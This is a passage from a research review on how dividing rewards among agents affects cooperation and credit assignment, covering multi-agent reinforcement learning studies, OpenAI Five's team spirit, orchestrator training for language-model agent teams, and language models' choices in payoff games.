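Their own method gives each agent two policies, one that learns from its individual reward and another that learns from the team reward. The individual policy plays the game, and both policies learn from that experience. Early in training, the method pulls the team policy towards the individual one so that the team policy picks up basic skills. Later, it pulls the individual policy towards the team one. In football, these agents averaged six goals a game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. Their final performance matched that of agents trained on the team reward alone, which suggests that the individual rewards sped up learning without changing its goal.

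### When one agent cares about its partner

In most of these experiments, a designer sets the rewards for the whole group. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked what a designer can achieve by changing only one agent. They call an agent prosocial if its training reward includes its partner's reward. Unlike a gift, this leaves the partner's own reward unchanged.

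The stag hunt suits this approach because both hunters prefer catching the stag together. In the earlier example, a hunter with individual reward chooses the stag only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will too, compared with 37.5% for one that weighs both rewards equally. Suppose only the first hunter is prosocial and each starts out 50% sure of the other. The first hunts the stag while the second hunts hares. If the first persists long enough, the second becomes more confident and joins in once its belief passes 75%. But the first may give up before then, because it keeps seeing its partner hunt hares.

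Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either hunter more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt stag, and that if either cares enough about its partner, both always do. The level of concern required can be very high. In the earlier example, a hare hunter catches the same amount whatever its partner does, so a hunter would have to care only about its partner. They mostly tested agents that weighted both agents' rewards equally, because an agent that cares more about its partner than itself may accept a large loss to give the partner a small gain.

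In experiments with two learning agents, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. Making one agent prosocial also helped in several grid games and an Atari game, where the agents had to learn long sequences of actions. The prosocial agent benefited too, because it shared in the better outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, if only one agent learns to cooperate for its partner's sake, the partner can exploit it.

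With five agents, the effect of making some of them prosocial depended on who interacted with whom. Making a central agent prosocial greatly improved cooperation when the other four played only with it. When everyone played with everyone else, even several prosocial agents sometimes made little difference.

They also made little difference in the weak-link game, where five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. The lowest effort determines what everyone receives, and each agent's own effort is then deducted from its reward. If all five choose an effort of 2 and one raises its effort to 3, its reward falls and the others' rewards stay the same. Even an agent that weights everyone's rewards equally therefore has no reason to raise its effort first.

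## Robots and hunters: direct comparisons of the two rewards

*Hierarchic Social Entropy* (Balch, 2000) describes teams of the same kind of robot that did better with team reward in soccer but with individual reward when collecting objects. Neither reward penalized a robot for its own movements, so no robot could gain by leaving the work to others.

### Robot soccer

Balch, in *Learning Roles* (1997), simulated matches between two teams of four robots. One team learned, while the other followed a fixed, hand-written strategy with three forwards and a goalie. All the robots had the same three skills: moving to the ball, getting between the ball and their own goal, and moving to the back of the field. Each robot chose a skill based only on whether it was already behind the ball, which allowed nine policies. A forward, for example, gets behind the ball and then moves towards it, while a goalie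 gets behind the ball and then moves to the back of the field.

The learning robots used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Under team reward, all four robots received 1 when their team scored and −1 when the opponents did. Under individual reward, only the robot closest to the ball received the 1 or −1. The two schemes therefore differed only in which robots received the reward.

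With each reward, Balch ran ten trials of 100 games. A game ended after ten goals in total.

| Result for the learning team | Individual reward | Team reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score against the fixed team | 4–6 | 6–4 |
| Roles after training | Four forwards | One forward, with the other three divided between goalies and mid-backs |
| Diversity of policies (0 to 2) | 0 | 1.5 |
| Policy changes per game after 100 games | 0.05 | 0.25 |

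A mid-back always tries to get behind the ball, even when it is already there. The diversity score is an entropy, −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the fraction of the team that follows a given policy. It is 0 when all four robots behave identically and 2 when all four differ. A team with one forward, one goalie and two mid-backs scores 1.5.

All ten teams with individual reward ended up with four forwards. The fixed team they played against differed in only one position, where it had a goalie. The average scores include early games, when the robots were still learning, so they don't measure exactly how much the lack of a goalie hurt these teams.

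Balch suggests that the robots didn't learn to defend because a goalie would be penalised whenever the opponents scored and would never earn a positive reward. For example, if an attack succeeds 50% of the time without a goalie and 20% with one, the goalie prevents an average of 0.3 goals per attack. But under individual reward, if the goalie is the closest robot to the ball, its average reward falls from 0 to −0.2, while a teammate avoids an average penalty of 0.5. Under team reward, every robot gains an average of 0.3.

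Teams with individual reward settled on their policies faster than teams with team reward. In one longer run of 1,000 games, their policies stopped changing. Some teams with team reward had not settled after 100 games because one robot kept switching between goalie and mid-back. This didn't stop them from winning, and the two roles may have been about equally useful to the team.

### Collecting objects

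In the second task, from Balch's *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999), one to eight simulated robots had ten minutes to find 40 red and blue objects and take each to the bin of its colour. Under individual reward, only the robot that made a delivery was rewarded, while under team reward every robot was. A third scheme, shaped reward, also gave robots individual rewards for progress, such as picking up an object or carrying it towards the correct bin.

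The robots trained for 300 trials in each of five randomly generated environments. Robots with individual or shaped reward collected about as many objects as the best hand-written strategy. Those with shaped reward learned faster but had no clear advantage by the end. Robots with team reward collected fewer objects, and their policies were the most diverse. Across the learning teams, the rank correlation between diversity and performance was −0.96, so the more diverse teams almost always did worse.

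Balch believes the results differ from those in soccer because soccer requires a team, while a single robot can collect objects alone, though he says the reasons aren't certain. The individual rewards also differed in how well they matched the group's goal. Each delivery added one to the team's total, so a robot that tried to maximise its own deliveries mostly helped the team, except when it got in another robot's way or took an object a teammate was about to collect. In soccer, a robot could help the team by defending and receive a lower reward for it.

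Team reward was also harder to learn from in the collecting task. A soccer robot had two situations and three skills, so it had six values to estimate. A collecting robot had nine yes-or-no facts about its surroundings and six skills, which gives 512 × 6 = 3,072 values, although some situations never occur. In a team of eight equally productive robots, seven of every eight team rewards a robot received would come from another robot's delivery and could reinforce an unrelated action.

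The collecting robots started with random policies, so their teams were most diverse before they had learned anything. This may help explain why diversity was associated with poor performance, and some of the diversity under team reward may have been left over from the start. The soccer robots all started with their values set to zero, so their different roles must have developed during training.

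Balch also tested policies learned in simulation on real Nomad 150 robots, which had ten minutes to collect 20 objects in a smaller area. A single robot collected an average of 8.4 objects, up from 0.2 before training, and a pair collected 14.6, up from 0.4. All of these robots had learned from individual reward, so the evidence that it works better than team reward comes only from simulation.

### Hunters with private costs

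Free-riding becomes possible when an agent's movements reduce its own reward. Zhao, Tang and colleagues studied this in a simulated hunt in *Sharing is Not Needed* (2021) and published a longer version in 2022. They asked whether sharing meat could explain why animals such as chimpanzees hunt together.

Groups of two to six predators chased one prey around two obstacles. The prey was also a learning agent, trained to avoid being caught. A predator that touched the prey had a 20% chance of killing it, and only a kill brought the predators a reward. Each predator also received a penalty equal to the force it used multiplied by a cost ratio, which ranged from 0 to 0.03. This penalty was never shared among the predators.

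The researchers divided the reward for each kill according to the predators' distances from the prey. Each predator's portion was proportional to

1/(1 + x)^z

where x is its distance from the prey beyond the minimum possible distance, and z is what they called the selfish index. Suppose one of two predators is touching the prey and the other is one unit farther away. With z = 0, each gets half. With z = 2, the closer predator gets 80%. The highest of the seven values they tested was 10,000, at which the closest predator takes practically everything.

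Each group trained for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps with the MADDPG algorithm. Every predator chose its actions from its own observations, but during training its critic network also received the others' observations and actions. The researchers then counted each group's kills against prey chosen at random from all the prey they had trained.

As groups grew, they made more kills if the closest predator took everything, but no more, and sometimes fewer, if they shared equally. In groups of six, kills rose steadily with the selfish index. The most selfish groups also did best at every prey speed tested.

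Movement costs reduced kills in all groups, but much more in groups that shared rewards equally. Those groups nearly stopped moving even when the cost was small, and they earned nothing once the cost ratio reached 0.01. The most selfish groups still made many kills at the highest cost ratio, 0.03.

The comparison of group sizes combines results from different cost ratios, including those at which equal sharers barely moved. It therefore doesn't show whether equal sharing would still have failed to help large groups if movement had no cost. The number of kills also doesn't measure collective return, which subtracts the predators' costs. The selfish groups used more force, so subtracting costs would have reduced their advantage.

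### Why equal sharers stopped moving

An example shows how private penalties could have caused this. Suppose there are four predators, and each one that chases adds one kill per episode. A kill is worth 1, and the penalty for chasing is 0.5. The table shows what one predator earns on average if the other three chase.

| How the group divides rewards | If it chases | If it stays still |
| --- | --- | --- |
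| The closest predator takes each kill | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal shares of each kill, private costs | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal shares of both kills and costs | 0.5 | 0.375 |

As in the public goods game, a predator does better by staying still if the group shares only the proceeds. If all four predators stay still, they each earn nothing instead of 0.5. The incentive to stay still is stronger in larger groups.

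The last row shows that equal sharing could still work if the predators also shared their costs. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show that every kind of shared reward would fail.

In soccer, individual reward left the team without a defender. The predators avoided a similar problem, even though blocking the prey's escape doesn't itself earn a reward. Zhao and colleagues show a predator moving to where it might block the prey instead of heading straight for it. This probably also served the predator's own interest, because prey that turned away from the others could run into it and earn it a reward. A soccer robot had no such chance of a reward when it blocked a shot.

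### Switching trained hunters to equal sharing

The equal sharers might have failed because they never learned to hunt together. To test whether sharing could at least maintain cooperation, Zhao and colleagues took predators that had already learned to hunt under individual reward and trained them for another 60,000 episodes, some with equal sharing and others with individual reward. They ran this test at cost ratios of 0 and 0.02.

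With a cost ratio of 0.02, the groups that switched to equal sharing got much worse. The 2021 version of the study reports that they also declined significantly when movement was free, but the 2022 version reports no change in that case.

The 2022 result, if right, suggests that the predators forgot how to hunt more because of incentives than because a shared reward is hard to learn from. The penalty for moving gave each predator a reason to do less. Teammates' actions added noise to each predator's share of the kills with or without the penalty, so if that noise alone had been enough to make the predators forget, they should have got worse without the penalty too.

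But difficulty in learning may have made the decline worse. A predator is penalized as soon as it moves, while any benefit comes later and depends on the other predators. It could therefore learn to avoid the penalty even when its share of the reward from extra kills would have outweighed it. Researchers could separate the two explanations with the test described earlier for distinguishing lazy agents from free-riders.

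The same test would also help to settle a disagreement about whether coordinated hunting is a Nash equilibrium under equal sharing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is not, because the predators abandoned it during further training. That does not prove their conclusion, since learning agents can also drift away from an equilibrium. In a later thesis, *Imagined We* (2023), Zhao describes joint hunting as the best equilibrium and says that the predators settled for a worse one in which nobody moved. If joint hunting was an equilibrium, no predator could have gained by stopping while the others continued, so free-riding on an active group would not explain the decline.

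For the same reasons, the study offers limited evidence about animals. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sharing is neither necessary nor sufficient to model coordinated hunting with reinforcement learning. They think this supports the view that chimpanzees hunt together out of self-interest and that sharing is a by-product. The successful selfish groups show that predators can learn to coordinate without sharing. The equal sharers' failure is harder to generalise because it depends on the costs, the learning algorithm and how the group divides each kill.

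### When hunters cannot agree on a target

Shared reward can also produce poor hunting when movement is free. Zhao describes another experiment in which three predators chased one, two or four prey and split the reward for every catch equally. The prey were faster than the predators, so the best strategy was for all three predators to keep chasing the same prey.

The predators did worse as the number of prey increased, even though more prey meant more opportunities to earn a reward. Each predator tended to turn towards the closest prey, so they didn't commit to the same target despite having the same goal. They had nothing to gain by free-riding, because moving carried no penalty.

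The thesis also describes a method called Imagined We that addresses this problem. Each predator guesses which prey the group is chasing and acts on that guess. It then updates the guess as it watches the others, so the predators can converge on one prey without communicating. With this method, performance did not fall significantly as the number of prey increased. The predators needed a better way to coordinate, which stronger individual rewards would not necessarily have provided.

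### Hidden gifts

An agent may also fail to cooperate because it cannot connect a helpful action with the reward that follows. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), using a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open. To get the larger reward, the first agent has to open its door and then drop the key so the other can use it.

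Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent has already used and dropped it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift. They named the task Manitokan after a practice among Plains Indigenous nations in North America, in which people left goods at effigies for others to use.

This is not a social dilemma, because an agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key and loses nothing by dropping it. The agent ends with 0.5 if it keeps the key, and both agents end with 1.5 if it drops the key and the other uses it. But dropping the key only brings a reward if the other agent has learned to find it and open its own door, so early in training it will often earn nothing. An agent that drops the key before opening its own door may also lose the reward for that door.

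Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning algorithms ten times each. All nine obtained the collective reward less often than agents that acted at random, which at least dropped the key by chance. The agents had memory, and a single agent could learn to fetch a key and open a door, so the basic task was not too hard for them.

Some of the methods that failed were designed for credit assignment, such as the counterfactual method of Foerster and colleagues and the value-decomposition method of Sunehag and colleagues. With both methods, agents stopped dropping the key and did badly at opening their own doors. Agents trained with MAPPO and IPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO, still learned to open their own doors but rarely got the collective reward.

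Malenfant and Richards believe shared estimates of future reward made the problem worse for some methods. If one agent keeps the key, the other earns nothing, and this adds noise to the estimate they both learn from. Agents that drop the key before using it also earn nothing, which can make dropping it look like a mistake in general.

The researchers then told the agents whether their door was open and whether they were holding the key, but this did not help. When the agents also received a record of their own last action, a plain policy gradient method began to succeed far more often than random play. MAPPO and the counterfactual method still failed, as did QMIX, another value-decomposition method.

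| Information available to the agent | Plain policy gradient | MAPPO, counterfactual method and QMIX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby squares | Below random | Below random |
| Door and key status added | Below random | Below random |
| Last action added | Well above random | Still failed |

Malenfant and Richards reasoned that agents needed to know they had dropped the key. With a memory and a record of its last action, an agent can connect the drop with the collective reward that arrives later. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with a memory could already have inferred the drop from the change in key status. The last action may have been an easier signal to learn from.

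The researchers also do not know why the methods based on PPO failed. PPO limits how much a policy can change in each update, and they suggest this may cause problems when the reward depends on another agent that is also changing. Removing either the individual or the collective reward made success less likely.

Even the successful agents varied widely in how often they cooperated. Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction to the policy gradient method to account for changes in the other agent's policy. One version used the other agent's policy, while a simpler one, called self-correction, used only the learning agent's own policy. Self-correction produced the most consistent cooperation, but it requires the designer to separate the individual and collective parts of the reward. The researchers also tested LOLA, an earlier method that uses the other agent's policy to anticipate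 how that agent will learn. LOLA could also solve the task, but its results were less stable.

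## What developers of large systems report

Training a large system can take months, so developers seldom repeat a run just to compare rewards. Their reports therefore show only that a reward worked once, alongside many other choices that may also have contributed.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself for ten months. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

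Five copies of one neural network controlled the heroes and learned with PPO. Some events, such as collecting gold (0.006 per unit) or dying (−1), changed the reward of a single hero. Others, such as winning the game, rewarded all five. A setting called team spirit then mixed each hero's reward with the team's average.

Team spirit is the weight w on the group average in the earlier formula, so with five heroes, a hero's own share of a reward it earns is 1 − 0.8w. The table shows how the heroes split the reward of 0.6 for collecting 100 gold.

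| Team spirit | Own share | Reward to the hero that collects the gold | Reward to each teammate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.456 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.216 | 0.096 |
| 1 (full sharing) | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Even with a team spirit of 0, the reward was partly shared, because every hero received 5 for a win. Team spirit also applied to penalties, so under full sharing the heroes split every penalty equally.

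Reward sharing matters when a stronger teammate could make better use of the gold. A hero that keeps 76% of its own reward loses 0.42 in immediate reward when it leaves 100 gold to a teammate. It loses 0.12 if it keeps 36%, and nothing under full sharing. Berner and colleagues report that the agents began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes as they improved, but they did not test whether team spirit caused this.

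The developers wanted a team spirit of 1, so that each hero would act for the whole team. They started with a lower value because it gave each hero a less noisy signal early in training, while it learned basic skills and tactics.

OpenAI Five's original training run went through more than twenty major changes to the game and the network, so Berner and colleagues trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version. They set team spirit to 0.3 and began raising it to 0.8 after 13 days. They had planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before then. By the end, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, whose team spirit had risen to 1.0. Rerun also avoided the repeated changes and used different settings for other parts of training, so this result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0.

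### What OpenAI compared

In an appendix, Berner and colleagues compared values of team spirit, but only in small runs covering about the first week of training. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Agents with a team spirit of 0 were the fastest to reach scores below 125, while those with a team spirit of 0.5 (an own share of 0.6) were the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

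The best degree of sharing therefore rose as the agents improved, which supports starting low. But the researchers lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, and the comparison ended while the agents were still far less skilled than the final system. It also measured how quickly agents reached a given score, so it doesn't show which setting eventually produces the most skilled agents. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a setting of 1.0 would be best later in training.

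Another small run tested a pure team reward, based only on winning or losing the game. These agents reached a score of 155, enough to beat the hand-written program consistently, but they needed far more experience than agents with the usual rewards. They seemed weaker early in each game and better at coordinating fights towards the end. The change removed detailed feedback as well as individual reward, so the run can't show how much of the delay came from sharing the reward.

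The developers also tried choosing team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents its value. They hoped this would encourage both selfish and selfless styles of play, but soon dropped it because it didn't seem to help.

In one case, more sharing may have made learning easier. Rerun's skill fell when its heroes began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that a hero drops when it dies and that anyone can pick up. The original run did not have this problem, perhaps because the developers introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that passing the item around made rewards more variable. Full sharing could remove some of this variation, since passing a Rapier between teammates changes which of them earns more but may hardly affect the team's average.

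### Team reward on StarCraft

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reported that PPO also learned well from team reward alone in a broader set of tests. It compared IPPO and MAPPO with methods that included QMIX. The critic in IPPO receives only one agent's observations, while the critic in MAPPO also receives information about the whole situation during training.

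Both versions did at least as well as QMIX on most of the 23 StarCraft battle maps with the same amount of experience. MAPPO matched or beat RODE, then one of the strongest methods, on 10 of 14 maps. The table gives median win rates over six runs for four battles between groups of marines.

| Learning team against opponents | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 against 6 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
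| 10 against 11 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| 25 against 25 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 27 against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

PPO also did well in simulated football, where all players received the sum of their individual rewards. Its success rate in six short scenarios ranged from 66% to 95%, compared with 3% to 16% for QMIX.

In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share one score, IPPO's average score fell from 24.0 with two players to 20.8 with five. MAPPO's fell only from 23.9 to 23.0. MAPPO's critic receives more information than IPPO's, which may have made the shared score easier to learn from, although adding players also changes the game.

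Yu and colleagues gave every method a shared reward, so they did not test whether individual rewards would have worked better. Their results show that agents can sometimes learn from a team reward without a special method for assigning credit.

### Why the shared reward was learnable

In theory, learning from shared rewards is hardest for very large groups, but the StarCraft teams had between 2 and 27 units. Bagnell and Ng's lower limit for 27 agents is only three trials. In the earlier noise calculation, where one agent needed 16 trials to detect the effect of an action, 27 agents would need 432, which is few for a simulator that can supply millions of steps.

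Sharing a network can further reduce the number of trials needed. Yu and colleagues used one policy network for all the units in a StarCraft team, so every unit's experience improved the same policy. Suppose 27 agents face the same choice and explore independently. Each trial gives 27 noisy estimates of how the action affects the team's average. Combining them divides the noise by √27, which cancels the disadvantage of the shared reward and brings the number of trials back to 16. The reduction is smaller when agents face different situations, because one agent's experience is then less useful to another.

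The agents also received only the team's reward, with no individual penalties, so none could gain by staying idle while the others fought. If an agent could have earned more by staying idle, training would have reinforced its idleness even with a shared network.

Small groups without private costs can still fail, however, as MAPPO did with only two agents in the hidden-gifts task.

### Training the leader and freezing the helpers

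Many teams of language models have a lead agent, or orchestrator, that divides a task and gives the parts to helpers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training only the orchestrator. The helpers are copies of an earlier version of the model, and their weights stay fixed.

The Kimi Team chose this design to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. A team may reach the right answer even though one helper made mistakes, or fail even though most helpers did good work. Rewarding every helper for the final answer would reinforce some mistakes and discourage some good work. With only one learner, the developers don't have to divide the reward. Because the helpers aren't trained, they can't learn to free-ride, but they also can't improve at their work.

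The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × bonus for creating helpers + λ₂ × bonus for finished subtasks

The first bonus addresses the orchestrator's tendency to settle into doing everything itself. But the orchestrator could collect that bonus by creating many helpers with nothing useful to do, so the second bonus rewards it when helpers complete their subtasks.

During training, the developers gradually reduce both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero. Otherwise, the bonuses could lead the orchestrator to use helpers even when they make success less likely. Suppose success is worth 1, using helpers lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and the bonuses for using them add up to 0.1. The orchestrator's average reward then rises from 0.60 to 0.65 when it uses helpers. Once the bonuses fall below 0.05, it gets more reward by working alone.

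On broad searches, the team of agents scored 79.0% on a measure of how accurately and completely it found the requested items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. These figures support using a team, but the Kimi Team did not compare frozen helpers with helpers that learned. The system in *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only its orchestrator, rewarding it for good results, low cost and workable plans.

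### A bonus for collaboration

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also rewards teamwork directly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a team in which a lead agent creates teammates that work on the same code and message one another. The reward combines the task result with a bonus for delegating and communicating and a penalty for delay. The penalty depends on the longest chain of sequential steps, so useful parallel work lowers it.

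DeepSeek compared the team with a single agent under the same time limits. On the ProgramBench programming tasks, the team came close to a full solution within eight hours in 30.0% of attempts, and the single agent did in 20.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours and the single agent scored 28.2%. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and it used the strongest team configuration it had observed.

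DeepSeek does not report a run without the collaboration bonus, so the gain could come from the bonus, the rest of the training, or having more agents. It also does not explain how it divides the reward among the agents. If all of them share the delay penalty, each has a reason to shorten the team's work. If each agent is penalized only for delays it causes, it might avoid slow but necessary jobs and leave them to teammates.

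### Comparing shared credit with frozen helpers

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of training research teams: training only the lead agent, training every agent on the team's result, and training every agent while adjusting each helper's credit for the quality of its report. The Kimi Team did not make this comparison.

In all three methods, the training signal depends on whether the team did better or worse than in its other attempts at the same question. In the third, a language model first labels each helper's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determines which signals that helper receives.

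| Label for the helper's report | If the team did better | If the team did worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | Positive signal | No signal |
| Neutral | Positive signal | Negative signal |
| Harmful | No signal | Negative signal |

The judge is given the correct answer and the evidence the helper found, but not the team's final answer. Its label does not estimate how the team would have done without the helper's report, as a difference reward would. If the judge's confidence is below 0.8, the report counts as neutral. The lead agent always learns from the team's result.

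On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web searches, teams with adjusted credit answered 73.49% correctly, compared with 71.00% for teams whose members all received the same credit. They also needed 24.5% fewer steps along the longest chain of work. The model scored lower than it had before reinforcement learning both when everyone was trained on the same credit and when only the lead was trained.

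These results support the Kimi Team's concern about ambiguous credit, but here freezing the helpers did not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that training a model only as a lead may also change how it behaves when the updated model is used as a helper. The result therefore may not apply to systems that keep using the original helpers. Shared credit also does not always make language models worse, since *Avalon-M1* improved with one collective reward for up to nine agents.

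### Evidence from systems in use

Moonshot now offers its agent team to the public. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, an undated product page, an orchestrator can direct up to 300 helpers, and the company still uses the training method it introduced with Kimi K2.5. The page reports that on large searches, the team needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer steps along its longest chain than a single agent does. It does not compare ways of rewarding the team.

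Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed research and public documentation up to May 2026 and considered Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but the public material Zhang examined doesn't show whether their developers use reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate.

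## Language models told how a payoff is divided

When a prompt states the payoffs, researchers can change one number, ask the model which action earns more, and see which action it takes. If the model answers correctly but doesn't cooperate, difficulty with credit assignment can't be the reason. The results may not carry over to training, and other parts of the prompt also affect the model's choices.

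In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for a repeated public goods game as computer code. The game doubled all contributions and split them equally, so in a group of four, each player got back half of its own contribution. The researchers asked for some strategies with a collective attitude and others with a selfish one. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible course of a seven-round game.

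| Model | Told to be collective | Told to be selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The payoffs were identical in both columns, so the difference came from the instruction. A model's response to a payoff therefore depends on the goal in the prompt, or on the goal it defaults to if the prompt gives none.

A team of models can fail because of incentives, when an agent loses more by helping than it gains, or because of procedure, when no agent asks for the right information, checks the result or reads a message in time. Changing how the payoff is divided directly addresses only the incentive problem.

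### Paying to warn another agent

In Malenfant's text game, the agents form a ring, and each can investigate only the next agent's options. An agent can pay k to find out which of those options is unsafe and then post a warning. Malenfant calls this investigation a query, and an agent that makes one gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own.

In one episode with two agents, the first agent's options have values of 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the second's have values of 11, 10, 7 and 5. Each agent's highest-valued option is unsafe. If both agents make queries and post warnings, they can avoid those options and choose the best safe ones, valued at 8 and 10. The values only determine which choice is correct. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and each agent earns another 0.50 if both do.

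The table shows the rewards at the standard query cost of 0.10, assuming that agents post accurate warnings, use them, and would choose wrongly without them.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a query | Makes a query | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Makes a query | Answers its own question | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Answers its own question | Makes a query | 0.50 | −0.10 |
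| Answers its own question | Answers its own question | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At this cost, the game is a stag hunt. It is stable for both agents to make queries, but also for neither to do so. A query is worthwhile only if an agent is more than 90% sure that its partner will make one too.

Malenfant also varied how the agents divide the team bonus, which totals 1 for two agents. If the partner is certain to help, a query earns an agent its share of that bonus but costs it k and the 0.35 for its own question. The query is therefore worthwhile when

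share of the team bonus > 0.35 + k

The 0.15 for a correct choice doesn't affect this comparison, because an agent's own choice depends on its partner's warning. An agent's share of the team bonus differs from the own share s in the earlier formulas because it applies only to the bonus, while the agent still bears the costs of helping. Helping therefore becomes more attractive as the agent's share of the bonus grows, but less attractive as s grows.

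If the agents split the bonus equally, each gets 0.50, so a query stops being worthwhile for an individual agent at a cost of 0.15. But as long as a query costs less than 0.30, both agents do better if both make queries than if neither does. Between these two costs, the game is a social dilemma with the kind of private cost that Holmström's theory describes. At a cost of 0.20, for example, each agent earns 0.45 if both make queries, but either could earn 0.50 by answering its own question instead.

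### How closely models follow their own payoffs

Malenfant tested the predicted boundary with scripted partners, so that a query always led to team success and answering the local question always led to team failure. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs and a range of shares. Malenfant estimated the share at which each model queried half the time and compared it with 0.35 + k. The last three columns show how often each model queried when querying would change its own payoff by −0.05, 0 or +0.05.

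| Model | Average error in the boundary | Loss of 0.05 | No change | Gain of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 made queries more than half the time at every share, so neither had a measurable boundary. When helping lowered their own payoff, Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of decisions and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, although both understood the payoffs. Their written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

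Opus 4.8 helped in only 14.8% of decisions where the loss was 0.05, well below its average across all losses, so it must have helped more often at some larger losses. Its small boundary error shows that its behaviour changed close to the predicted share, but does not show that it maximised its own payoff elsewhere.

Malenfant also ran the game without scripted partners, using the same model for both agents and dividing the bonus equally. The table shows how often the agents made queries.

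| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

Agents maximizing only their own payoff would have stopped making queries once the cost exceeded 0.15. Sol and Opus 4.8 often continued at costs up to 0.30, although Opus 4.8 made far fewer queries as the cost rose from 0.15 to 0.20. The models may have compared what both agents would earn if both helped with what they would earn if neither did, without considering what one agent could gain by changing its choice alone.

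Fable 5 almost stopped making queries when each one cost 0.15, although it had nearly always helped at a loss to itself in the scripted test. This is possibly because the scripts guaranteed that its help would lead to success, while a real partner might not do its part. Fable 5's teams never succeeded, even when queries were free. How often it helped scripted partners therefore poorly predicts how it behaves in a team.

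Larger groups make helping riskier. In a group of ten, each agent still earns 0.50 if the team succeeds, but success requires all ten to choose correctly. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent again has to be more than 90% sure that all nine others will help, so each of them must help about 98.8% of the time. Opus 4.8 made queries 90.0% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% in groups of ten.

Sol still made queries 96.0% of the time in groups of ten. If the nine others each helped at that rate independently, all nine would help in about 69% of episodes, and an agent would earn about 0.10 more on average by answering its own question. Sol therefore cooperated even though this lowered its own average payoff, perhaps because it overestimated how reliably the others would help.

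A model can also have a low query rate because it fails to follow the procedure. As the cost rose from 0 to 0.40, Muse Spark 1.1's query rate fell from 76.7% to 3.3%, and the share of its agents that gave valid replies throughout fell from 72.2% to 3.3%. Malenfant's program counted an unreadable choice as a decision not to make a query. Muse Spark 1.1 also never earned the reward for its own question. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, made queries 77.8% of the time, but only 9.2% of agents received a correct warning and acted on it. A larger share of the bonus would not by itself have fixed these errors.

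### Free-riding in public goods games

*Corrupted by Reasoning* left the goal out of the prompt. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, receiving 20 tokens in each round. In each round, players chose between a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven players were in one group, a player got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed.

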